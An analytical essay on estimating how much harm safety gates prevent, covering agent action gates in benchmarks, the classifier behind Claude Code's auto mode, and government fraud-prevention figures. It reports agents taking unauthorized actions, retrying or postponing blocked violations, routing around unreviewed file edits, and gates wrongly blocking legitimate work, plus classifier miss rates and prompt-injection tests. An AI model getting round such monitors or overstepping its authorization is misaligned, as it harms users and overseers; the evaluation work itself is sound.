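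Rerunning the whole episode, from the customer's first message to the agent's last, avoids that assumption. The agent and the simulated customer both see the refusal and respond to it.

Replay works better for comparing gates with each other. Shang and colleagues ran several gates on the same recorded calls from 1,070 episodes, half of which contained a violation. The gate they trained let a violation through in 8.2% of the violating episodes and blocked something in 7.5% of the others. Since the calls were the same for every gate, none could score better just because its agent happened to behave well. But the scoring doesn't account for what would happen after a block, so it can't show whether the agent would have tried again or finished the customer's task.

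An analyst who replays a fixed log and checks only the final result can also miss a change. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had three language models redo one important action from a recorded task, then executed the new action and replayed the original later steps. In 23 of 78 combinations of model and action, the new action failed to reproduce the original effect, yet the task still passed the benchmark's final check.

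### Why a pair of runs can't settle a single case

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the simulated customer is often a language model too, so two runs of the same task can differ even with the same setup.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 60% of runs, and a broken gate never blocks anything. If researchers pair each run with the gate off with a run with the gate on, 24% of the pairs will show a violation only with the gate off, which looks like a prevented violation. Another 24% will show a violation only with the gate on. The two groups cancel out, so the average correctly shows no effect, but anyone who infers cause and effect from a single pair will often be wrong.

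*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two versions of a gate for customer-service agents. One gave a bare refusal, and the other also explained which rule the agent had broken. The largest model failed 43 tasks with the explaining version that it solved with the bare one. The explanations can't have caused 35 of those failures, because the gate refused nothing in those runs and the agent never saw an explanation.

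A rerun may not contain the action that the gate blocked. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) restarted episodes just before a call that had been a violation in an earlier run. Without a gate, the model Gemma-4 committed a violation on its next turn in only 41% of these restarts. Executing the blocked call itself, as Shang and colleagues did, removes this source of uncertainty, but the agent's and customer's later actions still vary.

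Some simulations can remove the randomness. When Fayyazi and colleagues reran episodes with two of their models, all 600 step histories were identical. In such a simulation, a paired run does reveal the individual counterfactual, but only for one setting of the random choices. A provider can't fix real customers' choices this way.

### Extra successes on an airline benchmark

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested a gate on 50 simulated airline tasks. The booking tools would carry out any well-formed request, even one that broke the airline's written policy. Before each change to a booking, the gate checked the request against the database and a few fixed rules, such as which tickets a customer may cancel. If it rejected the request, it sent the agent the reason.

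The researchers ran each task five times with the gate and five times without it. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. It succeeded in 74 of 250 runs without the gate and 105 of 250 with it, and a repetition with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain. In the original experiment, 83 of the 250 gated runs had at least one rejection.

To find out whether the rejections explained the gain, they sorted the tasks by whether the gate ever fired, meaning that it rejected something in at least one of the five gated runs:

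| Tasks | Runs in each condition | Successes without the gate | Successes with the gate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate fired (26) | 130 | 18 | 43 | +25 |
| Gate never fired (24) | 120 | 56 | 62 | +6 |
| All (50) | 250 | 74 | 105 | +31 |

Reddy and colleagues summarize this as

overall effect ≈ share of tasks where the gate fires × average effect on those tasks.

The gate fired on 52% of tasks and raised their success rate by 19.2 percentage points, which accounts for 10 points of the overall 12.4-point gain. The other 2.4 points come from six extra successes on tasks where the gate never fired.

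The gate can't have caused those six, because a gate that rejects nothing doesn't change the run. The 95% interval for these tasks is −5.0 to 14.2 points, so chance could easily explain them. With a newer model, GPT-5.2, success on such tasks fell by 2.5 points.

The sorting may also have contributed. A task is in the second group only if the gate rejected nothing in any of the task's five gated runs. This selects tasks whose gated runs happened to go well, but applies no such filter to their ungated runs. Reddy and colleagues could have avoided this by running the gate in the ungated runs without letting it block anything, and recording what it would have rejected.

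The 25 extra successes come from comparing all 130 gated runs of the 26 tasks with 130 ungated runs. Nobody knows which ungated runs correspond to the 83 gated runs with a rejection, so dividing 25 by 83 does not give the gate's success rate.

The extra successes don't measure how many violations the gate prevented. On one task, the gate repeatedly blocked forbidden changes, but the agent still failed all five times because it kept triggering rejections instead of finding a permitted solution. Some of the extra successes may also have come from the explanations that accompanied the rejections, which told the agent what to fix.

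The rules differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues pooled several sets of runs and compared the rejections with the benchmark's reference solutions. All 161 rejections under the cancellation rule were correct, but only 2 of 42 under the baggage rule were.

### AgentGuard's gains and losses

Dai and Wang (2027) went further in *AgentGuard* and asked reviewers to judge the effect on each run. AgentGuard gives a coding agent written rules, drawn from records of earlier failures, before the agent acts. It blocks nothing, so it isn't a gate in the sense used here, but the study is still useful because attributing prevented harm to written rules raises the same problems as attributing it to a gate.

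Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attempted each of 100 programming tasks three times with the rules and three times without them. Each task had one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as changing unrelated files or reporting unsupported results, fell from 69% without the rules to 27% with them.

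Three reviewers then classified the 300 runs that used the rules. They credited AgentGuard with a safety gain in 129 runs, but in 29 of those the agent also left some legitimate work undone. In another 25 runs, the only effect was lost legitimate work. AgentGuard introduced new abnormal behaviour in seven runs, including one where legitimate work was also lost. The reviewers found no effect in the remaining 139.

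The net safety gain was therefore 129 − 7 = 122 runs. The total number of abnormal runs fell from 207 to 80, a difference of 127. The two figures are close, which gives some support for the total but little evidence that the individual labels are correct.

For example, suppose one task goes wrong in two of its three runs without the rules and in one of its three runs with them. No run in one group corresponds to a particular run in the other, so the runs can be paired in different ways. Depending on the pairing, the rules produced either one gain and no losses or two gains and one loss, but the net gain is one either way.

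The reviewers could also see which runs used the rules, because the record includes the instructions. They mostly agreed with each other, but they may have shared an expectation that the rules would help.

### What agents do after a block

After a gate blocks an action, the result depends on what the agent does next. AttriGuard is a gate meant to stop agents from obeying instructions planted in the material they read. Ahad and colleagues followed agents through 14 tasks, running each task five times with the gate on and five times with it off. In one version of each task, outside text contradicted the user.

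In that version, the agent produced the unauthorized outcome in 17 of 70 runs without the gate and 2 of 70 with it. The drop is 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 4 to 43. The interval is wide because the runs covered only 14 different tasks, and running one task five times adds much less information than running five different tasks.

The gate blocked 13 attempts at the unauthorized action. In 12 of those runs, the agent went on to do what the user had authorized. The gate also blocked nine authorized actions, and all nine runs ended without the outcome the user wanted. The authorized outcome occurred in 38 runs without the gate and 47 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

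Even a count of *correct* blocks would leave out the cost of the nine mistakes.

An intervention can also weaken later checks. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, a flaw let 18 of 168 sensitive actions skip the usual inspection after an intervention. Two of the 18 had the unauthorized effect. Other versions may not have this flaw, but testing each decision separately would not reveal one like it.

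Agents also retry refused actions. In the tests by Sankar and colleagues, the gate stopped 983 calls when its refusals included no explanation, but these represented only 620 distinct actions. One small model tried each refused action almost twice on average. When refusals included an explanation, the gate stopped 719 calls, representing 526 distinct actions. Counting blocked calls would therefore make the gate without explanations look better.

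Without a gate, the same tasks produced at least 33 forbidden calls that ran and changed something. The 983 blocks are about 30 times that minimum, while Yu and colleagues found only a twofold gap in their simulated bank. Retries explain part of the difference. About a third of the calls that the two versions of the gate stopped were already invalid, mostly because agents tried to use tools that belonged to the customer. Many of those calls would probably have failed without any gate.

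### Prevented or only postponed

If an agent tries again and succeeds, the first block only displaced the harm to later in the same session.

Fayyazi and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their gate uses a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to predict whether the model's next action will be unauthorized. The system replaces a flagged action, rather than refusing it, by making the model write that turn again while adjusting the activations to steer it away from the violation.

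The researchers first used the gate on a single turn and counted violations on that turn. They then used it on every action and followed the agent for up to 12 more turns, or six for Gemma-4:

| Model | Violations on one turn, without and with one check | Violations over the longer run, without and with a check on every action |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 41% and 5.5% | 68% and 15% |
| gpt-oss | 68.5% and 51% | 77% and 63% |
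| Muse | 17.5% and 9.5% | 38% and 17% |
| Qwen3.8 | 26.6% and 4.3% | 41% and 5% |

On a single turn, the gate seemed to prevent 71 violations by Gemma-4. But when those episodes continued without further checks, 70% of the violations happened within six turns, leaving about 21 that did not. The share that happened later was 59% to 65% for Qwen3.8 and Muse, and 16% for gpt-oss.

Checking every action worked much better for three of the models but did little for gpt-oss. Each task had a twin in which one changed fact made the same action legitimate, and checking every action lowered Gemma-4's completion rate on those twins from 100% to 94%. When the system instead sent repeated flags to an approver, Gemma-4's completion rate returned to 100% and violations fell to 9%. The approver was simulated and applied the correct permission rule, which a busy human reviewer might not always do.

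Even these figures may count some postponed violations as prevented, because an agent could break the rule on the thirteenth turn. A real user could also try again the next day or with another provider, and a single-session test can't detect either.

### From tests to real use

Testers usually choose tasks that give a model many chances to misbehave. In 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute ran tests with safety classifiers switched off and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. These runs show what can happen without a gate, but the 8% rate depends on the tasks the testers picked and may not hold for ordinary sessions.

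The choice of test tasks can greatly change a gate's measured effect. Reddy and colleagues' gate raised success by 12.4 points across all 50 airline tasks, but by 30 points on eight tasks selected because they often led to violations.

If the only difference between the test and real use is the mix of cases, an analyst can correct for it by reweighting:

effect in real use = Σ (share of real cases of type g × average effect on type g in the tests), summed over the types g.

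Suppose a gate raises success by 20 points on cancellation requests and has no effect on anything else. If cancellations are half of the test tasks but 5% of an airline's real requests, the overall gain falls from 10 points in the tests to 1 point in use.

Reweighting can also change the share of blocked episodes that contain a violation. Half of the episodes that Shang and colleagues used contained a violation, so about 92% of the episodes their gate blocked did too. If only 100 of 100,000 real episodes contained a violation and the gate's error rates stayed the same, it would stop about 92 of the violations and wrongly block about 7,500 harmless episodes. Only about 1% of the blocked episodes would contain a violation.

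The correction works only for types of case that the tests include. If a tenth of the airline's requests are for group bookings and none of the test tasks were, overlap fails again, between tested and deployed cases. An analyst can restore it by using broader types, such as "all bookings", but must then assume that the gate works equally well on group and individual bookings.

Reweighting also assumes that the gate has the same effect on a given type of case in both places, which could be false for several reasons.

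The surrounding system may already enforce the rules. Reddy and colleagues tested their gate on simulated retail tasks, where the tools themselves refuse many forbidden changes. The agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without the gate and 37 with it. The gate had few violations left to prevent, and a mistake in one of its rules blocked some legitimate retries. An estimate from the airline tasks would be far too high for a company whose software works like the retailer's.

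The gate may also make more mistakes on unfamiliar material. Shang and colleagues' gate blocked something in 12 of 18 compliant episodes from a separate collection of multi-agent records, compared with 7.5% in their own tests. The sample was small, and the new episodes contained about 15 calls each, which gave the gate more chances to make a mistake, but the 7.5% rate would still have been a poor predictor of the result on these records.

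The effect can also vary by model, as the results for Gemma-4 and gpt-oss show. A provider that updates its model every few months would need to repeat the tests after each update.

Attackers also adapt to refusals, but most tests keep the attacks fixed. Ahad and colleagues used one standard conflicting instruction, and Shang and colleagues evaluated every gate on the same set of attacks. Reweighting can't correct for new attacks, because they have no counterpart among the test cases.

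Finally, these tests count broken rules, and a broken rule may cost a real company anything from nothing to a great deal. If a gate stops 20 forbidden cancellations in every 1,000 sessions, the harm prevented depends on how many of them the airline would have noticed and reversed the same day. A simulated booking system has no real customers or staff, so that number has to come from the airline's own records.

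## The evidence for Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has studied a gate in its own coding agent, Claude Code, both in tests and in records of real use. Claude Code can run shell commands, change files and send data over the internet. By default, it used to ask the user to approve most of these actions. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) claims that auto mode "prevents more harmful actions" than manual approval.

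### What the classifier reviews

According to Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only actions run without review. So do edits to files in the project folder, because the user can check those later in the version history. Almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

The classifier is a language model. Its first pass gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a second pass reasons more carefully about anything flagged. More than twenty rules list what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending private data to an outside service. The classifier also checks whether the user authorized the action. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read, so text planted there can't influence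 it directly.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

### Manual approval, no approval and careful review

Suppose auto mode blocks a command that would have deleted a company's customer database. Whether the block prevented the deletion depends on how the user would have worked without auto mode. If she had switched off permission checks, the command would have run. If she clicked through prompts out of habit, she would probably have approved it. If she read every prompt carefully, she would have refused it, so the block prevented nothing.

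In March, Anthropic called auto mode a "substantial improvement" on having no approval, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. The August post compares auto mode with the average user clicking through prompts, which is sensible for choosing a default setting. But "manual approval" covers a wide range of habits. By Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.

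Users approve 97% of the prompts they see. This rate doesn't show whether they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the actions were safe. Testing whether people notice danger requires showing them actions known to be dangerous.

Whether a gate appears to prevent any harm can depend on what it is compared with. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off and no additional safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves, so there was almost nothing left for the gate to prevent. Trajectory Labs had developed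 the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks developed against the newer ones might have left more for the gate to prevent.

### The tester study

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

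The testers refused 143 of the commands and auto mode blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

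This is strong evidence about the reviewers' decisions. Both reviewers ruled on every command, so a difference in the commands they saw can't explain the result, and a split of 800 to 6 is far too lopsided to be chance. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The same table gives a different number for each comparison. Compared with no approval, auto mode stopped 937 dangerous commands. It stopped 794 more than these testers did (800 − 6) and 116 fewer than a reviewer careful enough to refuse all 1,053 would have. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) makes a similar point about the 11% that auto mode missed, though he agrees that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

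The 89% may be less precise than an estimate from 1,053 independent sessions. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If the sessions shared 20 commands, the study tested the classifier on 20 problems, some of them many times. The study also doesn't report how often auto mode would have blocked the harmless commands in the same sessions, which matters because a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

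The testers' 13.6% may not match the rate for real users, either. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where they would have lost nothing if a file was deleted, so they may have approved commands they would have refused at work. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

### From decisions to harm

Nothing dangerous ran in the study, so it has no outcomes. An estimate of the harm that auto mode prevents compared with manual approval would need three factors:

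prevented harm ≈ dangerous commands proposed × difference in the share allowed × average harm per command.

The study measures only the second factor, which was 794/1,053, or about 75 percentage points. It fixed the first factor at one dangerous command per session. If the real rate were one per 100 sessions, then in 100,000 sessions auto mode would stop about 750 dangerous commands that users would have approved. At one per 10,000 sessions, it would stop seven or eight. The third factor is Y(0), less any harm the agent does by another route after the block.

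Auto mode can also change what the agent proposes. Anthropic's documentation, *permission modes*, explains that the mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. In a companion piece of customer stories, *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Claude could make more mistakes if it does more work while asking fewer questions.

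In the tester study, testers allowed 910 dangerous commands and auto mode allowed 116, so the agent would have to propose nearly eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode before the same number got through. This margin applies only to actions the classifier reviews. It doesn't cover file edits in the project folder, which auto mode lets through unchecked, whereas manual mode asks the user about most file edits.

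### Serious harm in flagged sessions

To study real harm, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a production database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

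Unlike the tester study, this comparison concerns things that actually happened. But the percentages describe flagged sessions, and the claim is about all sessions. The two are related by

harmful share of all sessions = (share flagged × harmful share of flagged) + (share not flagged × harmful share of the rest).

Anthropic reports one of these quantities for each mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions. In an invented example, each mode has 100,000 sessions and the pipeline flags every harmful one:

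| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The percentages match Anthropic's exactly, yet both modes caused the same amount of harm. The pipeline flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode. This could happen if auto mode sessions are longer and contain more that could trigger a flag, or if the pipeline flags sessions for containing a blocked attempt.

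The claim could also understate the difference between the modes. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 sessions in each mode, there were 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 24 in auto mode, as the claim implies. If it flagged only 500 in auto mode, there were 12 harmful sessions in that mode. The post doesn't report how many sessions each mode had, how many of them the pipeline flagged, or what triggers a flag, so readers can't rule out any of these cases.

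Anthropic adds that the gap held at every severity level it tested. This doesn't solve the problem, because every level uses the same flagged sessions, and extra harmless sessions in the auto mode group would lower that group's percentage at every level.

### Who chooses which mode

Even complete counts would leave a second problem, which is that people choose whether to use auto mode. It wasn't yet the default in May and June, so most people in it had chosen it or worked for a company that had. Users can also switch modes during a session, and some do so because of the risk. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes of this kind.

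If many users follow that advice, the sessions that could do serious damage will be concentrated in manual mode. Suppose serious harm happens only in production work, and both modes are equally safe there. If production work were 2.6 times as common among flagged manual sessions as among flagged auto mode sessions, that alone would produce the gap between 6.3% and 2.4%. Selection could also hide a benefit of auto mode, for example if the most careful users stayed with manual approval.

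Using a model as the grader could also bias the comparison. The classifier allows an action when it judges the action harmless or authorized, and the grader later makes much the same judgement. If they make the same mistakes, the grader will miss some of the harm that got past the classifier, and auto mode will look safer than it is. This would affect manual sessions less, because the people approving those actions make different mistakes. The grader must also decide whether a user who clicked "approve" on a harmful command had asked for it, which comes up mainly in manual mode. The post gives no figures on how well the grades agree with human judgement.

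### Why the miss rates run from 6% to 81%

The March post gives an earlier measure of auto mode's errors. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried something dangerous that went beyond what an employee had asked for. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for the classifier to catch. It also can't show whether auto mode beats manual approval, because a person had caught every refused action in it. Anthropic used its test set of such actions to tune the first pass and to choose what the classifier sees, so the miss rate on new cases could be higher.

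A month later, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a miss rate of 81% in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks in simulated computer systems, such as cancelling an old job for a certain ticket when similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 of which affected things the user had not authorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 and blocked 22 of the 111 authorized actions.

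The 81% includes 51 missed actions that the classifier never reviewed. When the expected command was unavailable, the agent often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects, and auto mode allows such edits without review. The simulation counted changing the file as deleting the object, but in a real company the objects are often on a remote server, where editing a local file would not affect them. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unauthorized actions it did review, or 70%.

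Ji and colleagues stress that their result isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's 52 cases are actions that stood out enough for someone at the company to object, while the 142 in the stress test come from tasks designed to put authorized and unauthorized targets side by side. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. The stress test consists almost entirely of that kind of problem, so one would expect a much higher miss rate.

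Other tests used simulated data theft and attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic to find weaknesses:

| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated data theft (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic's fixes | Not reported | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester study (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% |
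| Real cases that somebody noticed (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
| Unauthorized actions in ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81% |

Auto mode's miss rate in real use depends on the mix of dangerous actions it encounters. If a tenth of them resembled the ambiguous tasks and the rest resembled the commands in the tester study, it would miss 18%. If half did, it would miss 46%. Nobody has published the real mix. The classifier has also changed since the spring, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and now uses Sonnet 5 by default.

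### Independent tests against no approval

A low miss rate doesn't show how much harm a gate prevents, since the agent might have done no damage without it. Two outside research groups therefore ran the same tasks with and without a gate, as in the paired tests described earlier.

In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, the agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without approval and 42 with auto mode. With one run per task, chance could easily explain the difference. Safe completions rose from 14 to 19 out of 32 on tasks about restarting services, fell from 7 to 6 out of 32 on tasks about deleting old stored objects, and stayed the same on the other two kinds of task. A task counts as a safe completion only if the agent finishes it, so this measure excludes tasks where auto mode stopped the harm but the agent then gave up.

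*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured harm more directly, on 682 programming tasks, each with a specific way to go wrong. The agent caused that harm in 19.7% of tasks without approval and 14.8% with auto mode. Safe completions fell from 57.4% to 44.0%, so in this test auto mode also prevented a good deal of legitimate work.

This is about a quarter less harm, but the result doesn't transfer directly to Anthropic's product. The researchers used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier. They ran auto mode inside Claude Code and the ungated agent in different software, which may account for some of the difference. They also ran each task only once.

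In a second set of 102 tasks, the damage was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. The harm rate was 71.6% without approval and 62.7% with auto mode. In one case, the user asked for a database migration, and the command for it also deleted three tables, though nothing in its text showed this. The harm rate fell to 6.9% when Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier with their own system, which first runs each command in a sandbox and examines its effects.

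Willison had raised a similar worry in August. He described a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to run an ordinary-looking setup command that steals data, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. The tester study can't resolve his worry, because its commands were clearly dangerous from their text.

### "Doing real work" at Gusto

Anthropic also cites Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. The post calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks." The figure comes from the Gusto team's own analysis, and neither post reports whether anyone checked which blocks were correct.

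Mistaken blocks alone could produce a figure of 10%. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At that rate, the chance of at least one mistaken block in a session of 26 harmless calls is

1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10%.

Gusto's error rate and session lengths may be quite different, so this doesn't show that its blocks were mistakes. One engineer there told Vorwerck that the classifier's reason for stopping him made sense. But the 10% figure would be the same if the classifier had stopped nothing dangerous. It also can't show that legitimate work continued undisturbed, which depends on how many blocks were wrong and how long people took to get around them.

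Gusto could learn much more by randomly sampling 200 blocks and asking the people involved whether they had wanted the action. Running the same commands in a sandbox would show some of the damage they would have done. In its post, Anthropic also describes three incidents at its own company that it credits auto mode with preventing, but three chosen cases can't show how often blocks are correct.

### Concessions and missing data

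Anthropic is fairly open about the gate's limits. In the August post, it says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and warns against taking Apollo Research's 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. In the March post, it calls the 17% "the honest number" and advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems. It warns in the documentation that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety.

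The claim that auto mode prevents more harm than manual approval would be much stronger with the number of sessions in each mode, the number flagged, and the reasons for the flags. Anthropic probably already has this information. To find harm that the pipeline missed, Anthropic could grade a random sample of unflagged sessions. Human graders could check some of the model's grades without knowing which mode each session used.

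None of this would solve the problem of users choosing their own mode. Randomly releasing blocked actions would avoid that problem, but many are too dangerous to release. A safer option is to randomize the default setting. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps the following week. In a rollout like this, a company could switch a random half of accounts a month before the rest, while still letting everyone change the setting.

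Anthropic would then compare all sessions in the two halves, whichever mode people ended up using. The difference would be the effect of the new default, including any harm from longer sessions and unreviewed edits. This effect would be smaller than that of auto mode itself, because some people in each half would switch. If the early half had 24 seriously harmful sessions in 100,000 and the other half had 63, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

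## Official figures for prevented fraud

Fraud is easier to quantify than a break-in or a deleted database because a government that stops a fraudulent payment knows how much the payment was for. But that amount equals the money saved only if the payment was in fact fraudulent, the government would never have recovered the money, and the fraudster didn't succeed on a second attempt. Official totals for prevented fraud depend heavily on what officials assume about these three conditions.

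### The US Treasury's $4 billion

The US Treasury makes about 1.4 billion payments a year for federal programs, worth more than $6.9 trillion. In October 2024 it announced that it had prevented and recovered over $4 billion in fraudulent and improper payments in fiscal 2024, up from $652.7 million the year before. Improper payments are payments the government shouldn't have made, or made in the wrong amount, so they include honest mistakes.

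Government Executive's *AI tools helped Treasury recover billions in fraud and improper payments* (2024) gives the four parts of the total, which CDO Magazine lists as either prevention or recovery:

| Source of the savings | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and prioritizing high-risk transactions | $2.5 billion | Prevention |
| Identifying check fraud faster with machine learning | $1 billion | Recovery |
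| Expanding risk-based screening | $500 million | Prevention |
| Efficiencies in the payment schedule | $180 million | Prevention |

The list mentions machine learning only for the $1 billion of check fraud. A Treasury spokesperson said the department also uses it to flag possible fraud schemes, so it may have contributed to the other parts, but the Treasury did not say how much. Gizmodo's headline, *US Treasury Says AI Tools Prevented $1 Billion of Fraud in 2024*, describes the recovered money as prevented fraud.

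The difference matters because recovery is observed. The money left the Treasury and came back, so someone can add up the receipts. But because the money did leave, no gate stopped those checks.

Crediting machine learning with the whole $1 billion still requires a counterfactual estimate, because staff would have recovered some of the money without it. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M*, the department introduced the process at the start of fiscal 2023, after check fraud had risen 385% nationwide since the pandemic. Recoveries may therefore have grown partly because there was more fraud.

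The other $3.18 billion, about three-quarters of the total, is inferred. The Treasury told Government Executive that it couldn't give more details or examples because of "the nature of the schemes." Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the $2.5 billion covers every high-risk payment the Treasury stopped or only those that an investigation confirmed as fraudulent. It is reasonable to keep the warning signs secret, because fraudsters could use them, but the Treasury could publish how many payments it stopped and what share it confirmed as fraud without revealing those signs.

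The comparison with the previous year is also unclear. The Treasury confirmed that the $652.7 million for fiscal 2023 included $154.9 million in prevented improper payments and $346.2 million in recovered ones, which leaves about $152 million unexplained. If the Treasury measured prevention the same way in both years, the amount prevented grew twentyfold. Better screening could explain part of that growth, and so could counting stopped payments that earlier totals left out.

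### Later totals and the death-records pilot

The Treasury's newer figures are larger and harder to break down. Its Do Not Pay service checks payees against sources such as death records and lists of barred contractors. U.S. Treasury's *Do Not Pay* claims that the department and the service helped agencies "prevent, detect, and recover" $11.7 billion in *potential* fraud and improper payments in fiscal 2025. U.S. Treasury's *About Do Not Pay* gives the same amount without the word "potential." Some payments flagged as potential fraud turn out to be legitimate, and the government may never recover a bad payment it detects too late.

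In *Statement of Renata Miskell*, Miskell (2026) told Congress on behalf of the Treasury that the department had "prevented and recovered" over $1.9 billion in check fraud across fiscal 2024 and 2025. The Treasury had earlier described its $1 billion for 2024 as recovery alone, so the newer figure mixes recovered money, which is observed, with prevented fraud, which is inferred.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined some of this work. In *Fraud and Improper Payments*, its chief scientist, Thomas (2025), warned that a model can misclassify legitimate payments as improper, delaying or denying money to people on Social Security. He also thought it unclear whether government data reliably record which past payments were fraudulent. Estimating prevented fraud from stopped payments requires that information. Thomas did not assess the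 $4 billion figure.

In December 2023, the Treasury's Do Not Pay service gained three years of access to the government's full file of deaths. Previously, it had only a version without the states' records. GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026) reports the Treasury's estimate that the full file helped it prevent, identify or recover $113.5 million in 2024, at a cost of $4.6 million. The Treasury based this estimate on payments that agencies had identified as improper, its own analytics projects and feedback from agencies. GAO describes the estimate but evaluated how the government pays states for the records, not the estimate itself.

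The full file should be compared with the older, incomplete one. The number of death matches rose by 174% in 2024, so about 64% of that year's matches were additional. If the $113.5 million covered every match, and each was worth the same, only about $72 million would be attributable to the full file. Even that would be slightly too high, because agencies also ran about 10% more searches.

The Treasury projected net benefits of $337 million over the three years by assuming that benefits would grow 5% a year. That growth adds only about $17 million. The accuracy of the first-year figure matters far more, because the projection counts it in each of the three years.

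A later claim about dead payees is easier to interpret, because a death is much easier to verify than an intention to defraud. The Cato Institute's *Treasury’s Do Not Pay System Prevents Nearly $100 Million in Payment Errors* (2026) repeats the Treasury's count of more than 4,900 stopped payments, worth $99 million, since March 2025. But the government recovers some payments to dead people, so the eventual loss would probably have been below $99 million.

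National totals can't show whether these estimates are right. GAO's *Payment Integrity* reports $186 billion in improper payments for fiscal 2025, up from $162 billion the year before, but the increase came largely from programs that had reported no estimate that year.

### The UK's savings framework

The UK Government's *Fraud Prevention Savings Framework* (2026), which British and Australian fraud agencies issued with an international forum in May, sets out how a public body should calculate its savings from preventing fraud. Its example is an invented subsidy for green homes that costs $200 million in its first year and grows by 8% a year. Officials want to replace the subsidy's paper claim forms with a digital process that checks installers' identities and requires photographs of their work.

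Officials first need a **baseline**, usually the rate of fraud and error before the new control. The framework ranks fraud loss measurement as the most robust way to get one. In this method, officials draw a statistically valid sample of payments and check each against outside evidence. A fraud risk assessment, in which experts judge how likely and how costly each kind of fraud is, takes fewer resources but gives an approximation. Simple program data, such as total spending or the fraud already detected, is quicker to use but less robust than either. For a new program with no data, officials can use the rate from a similar program, but they need to check that the two are comparable.

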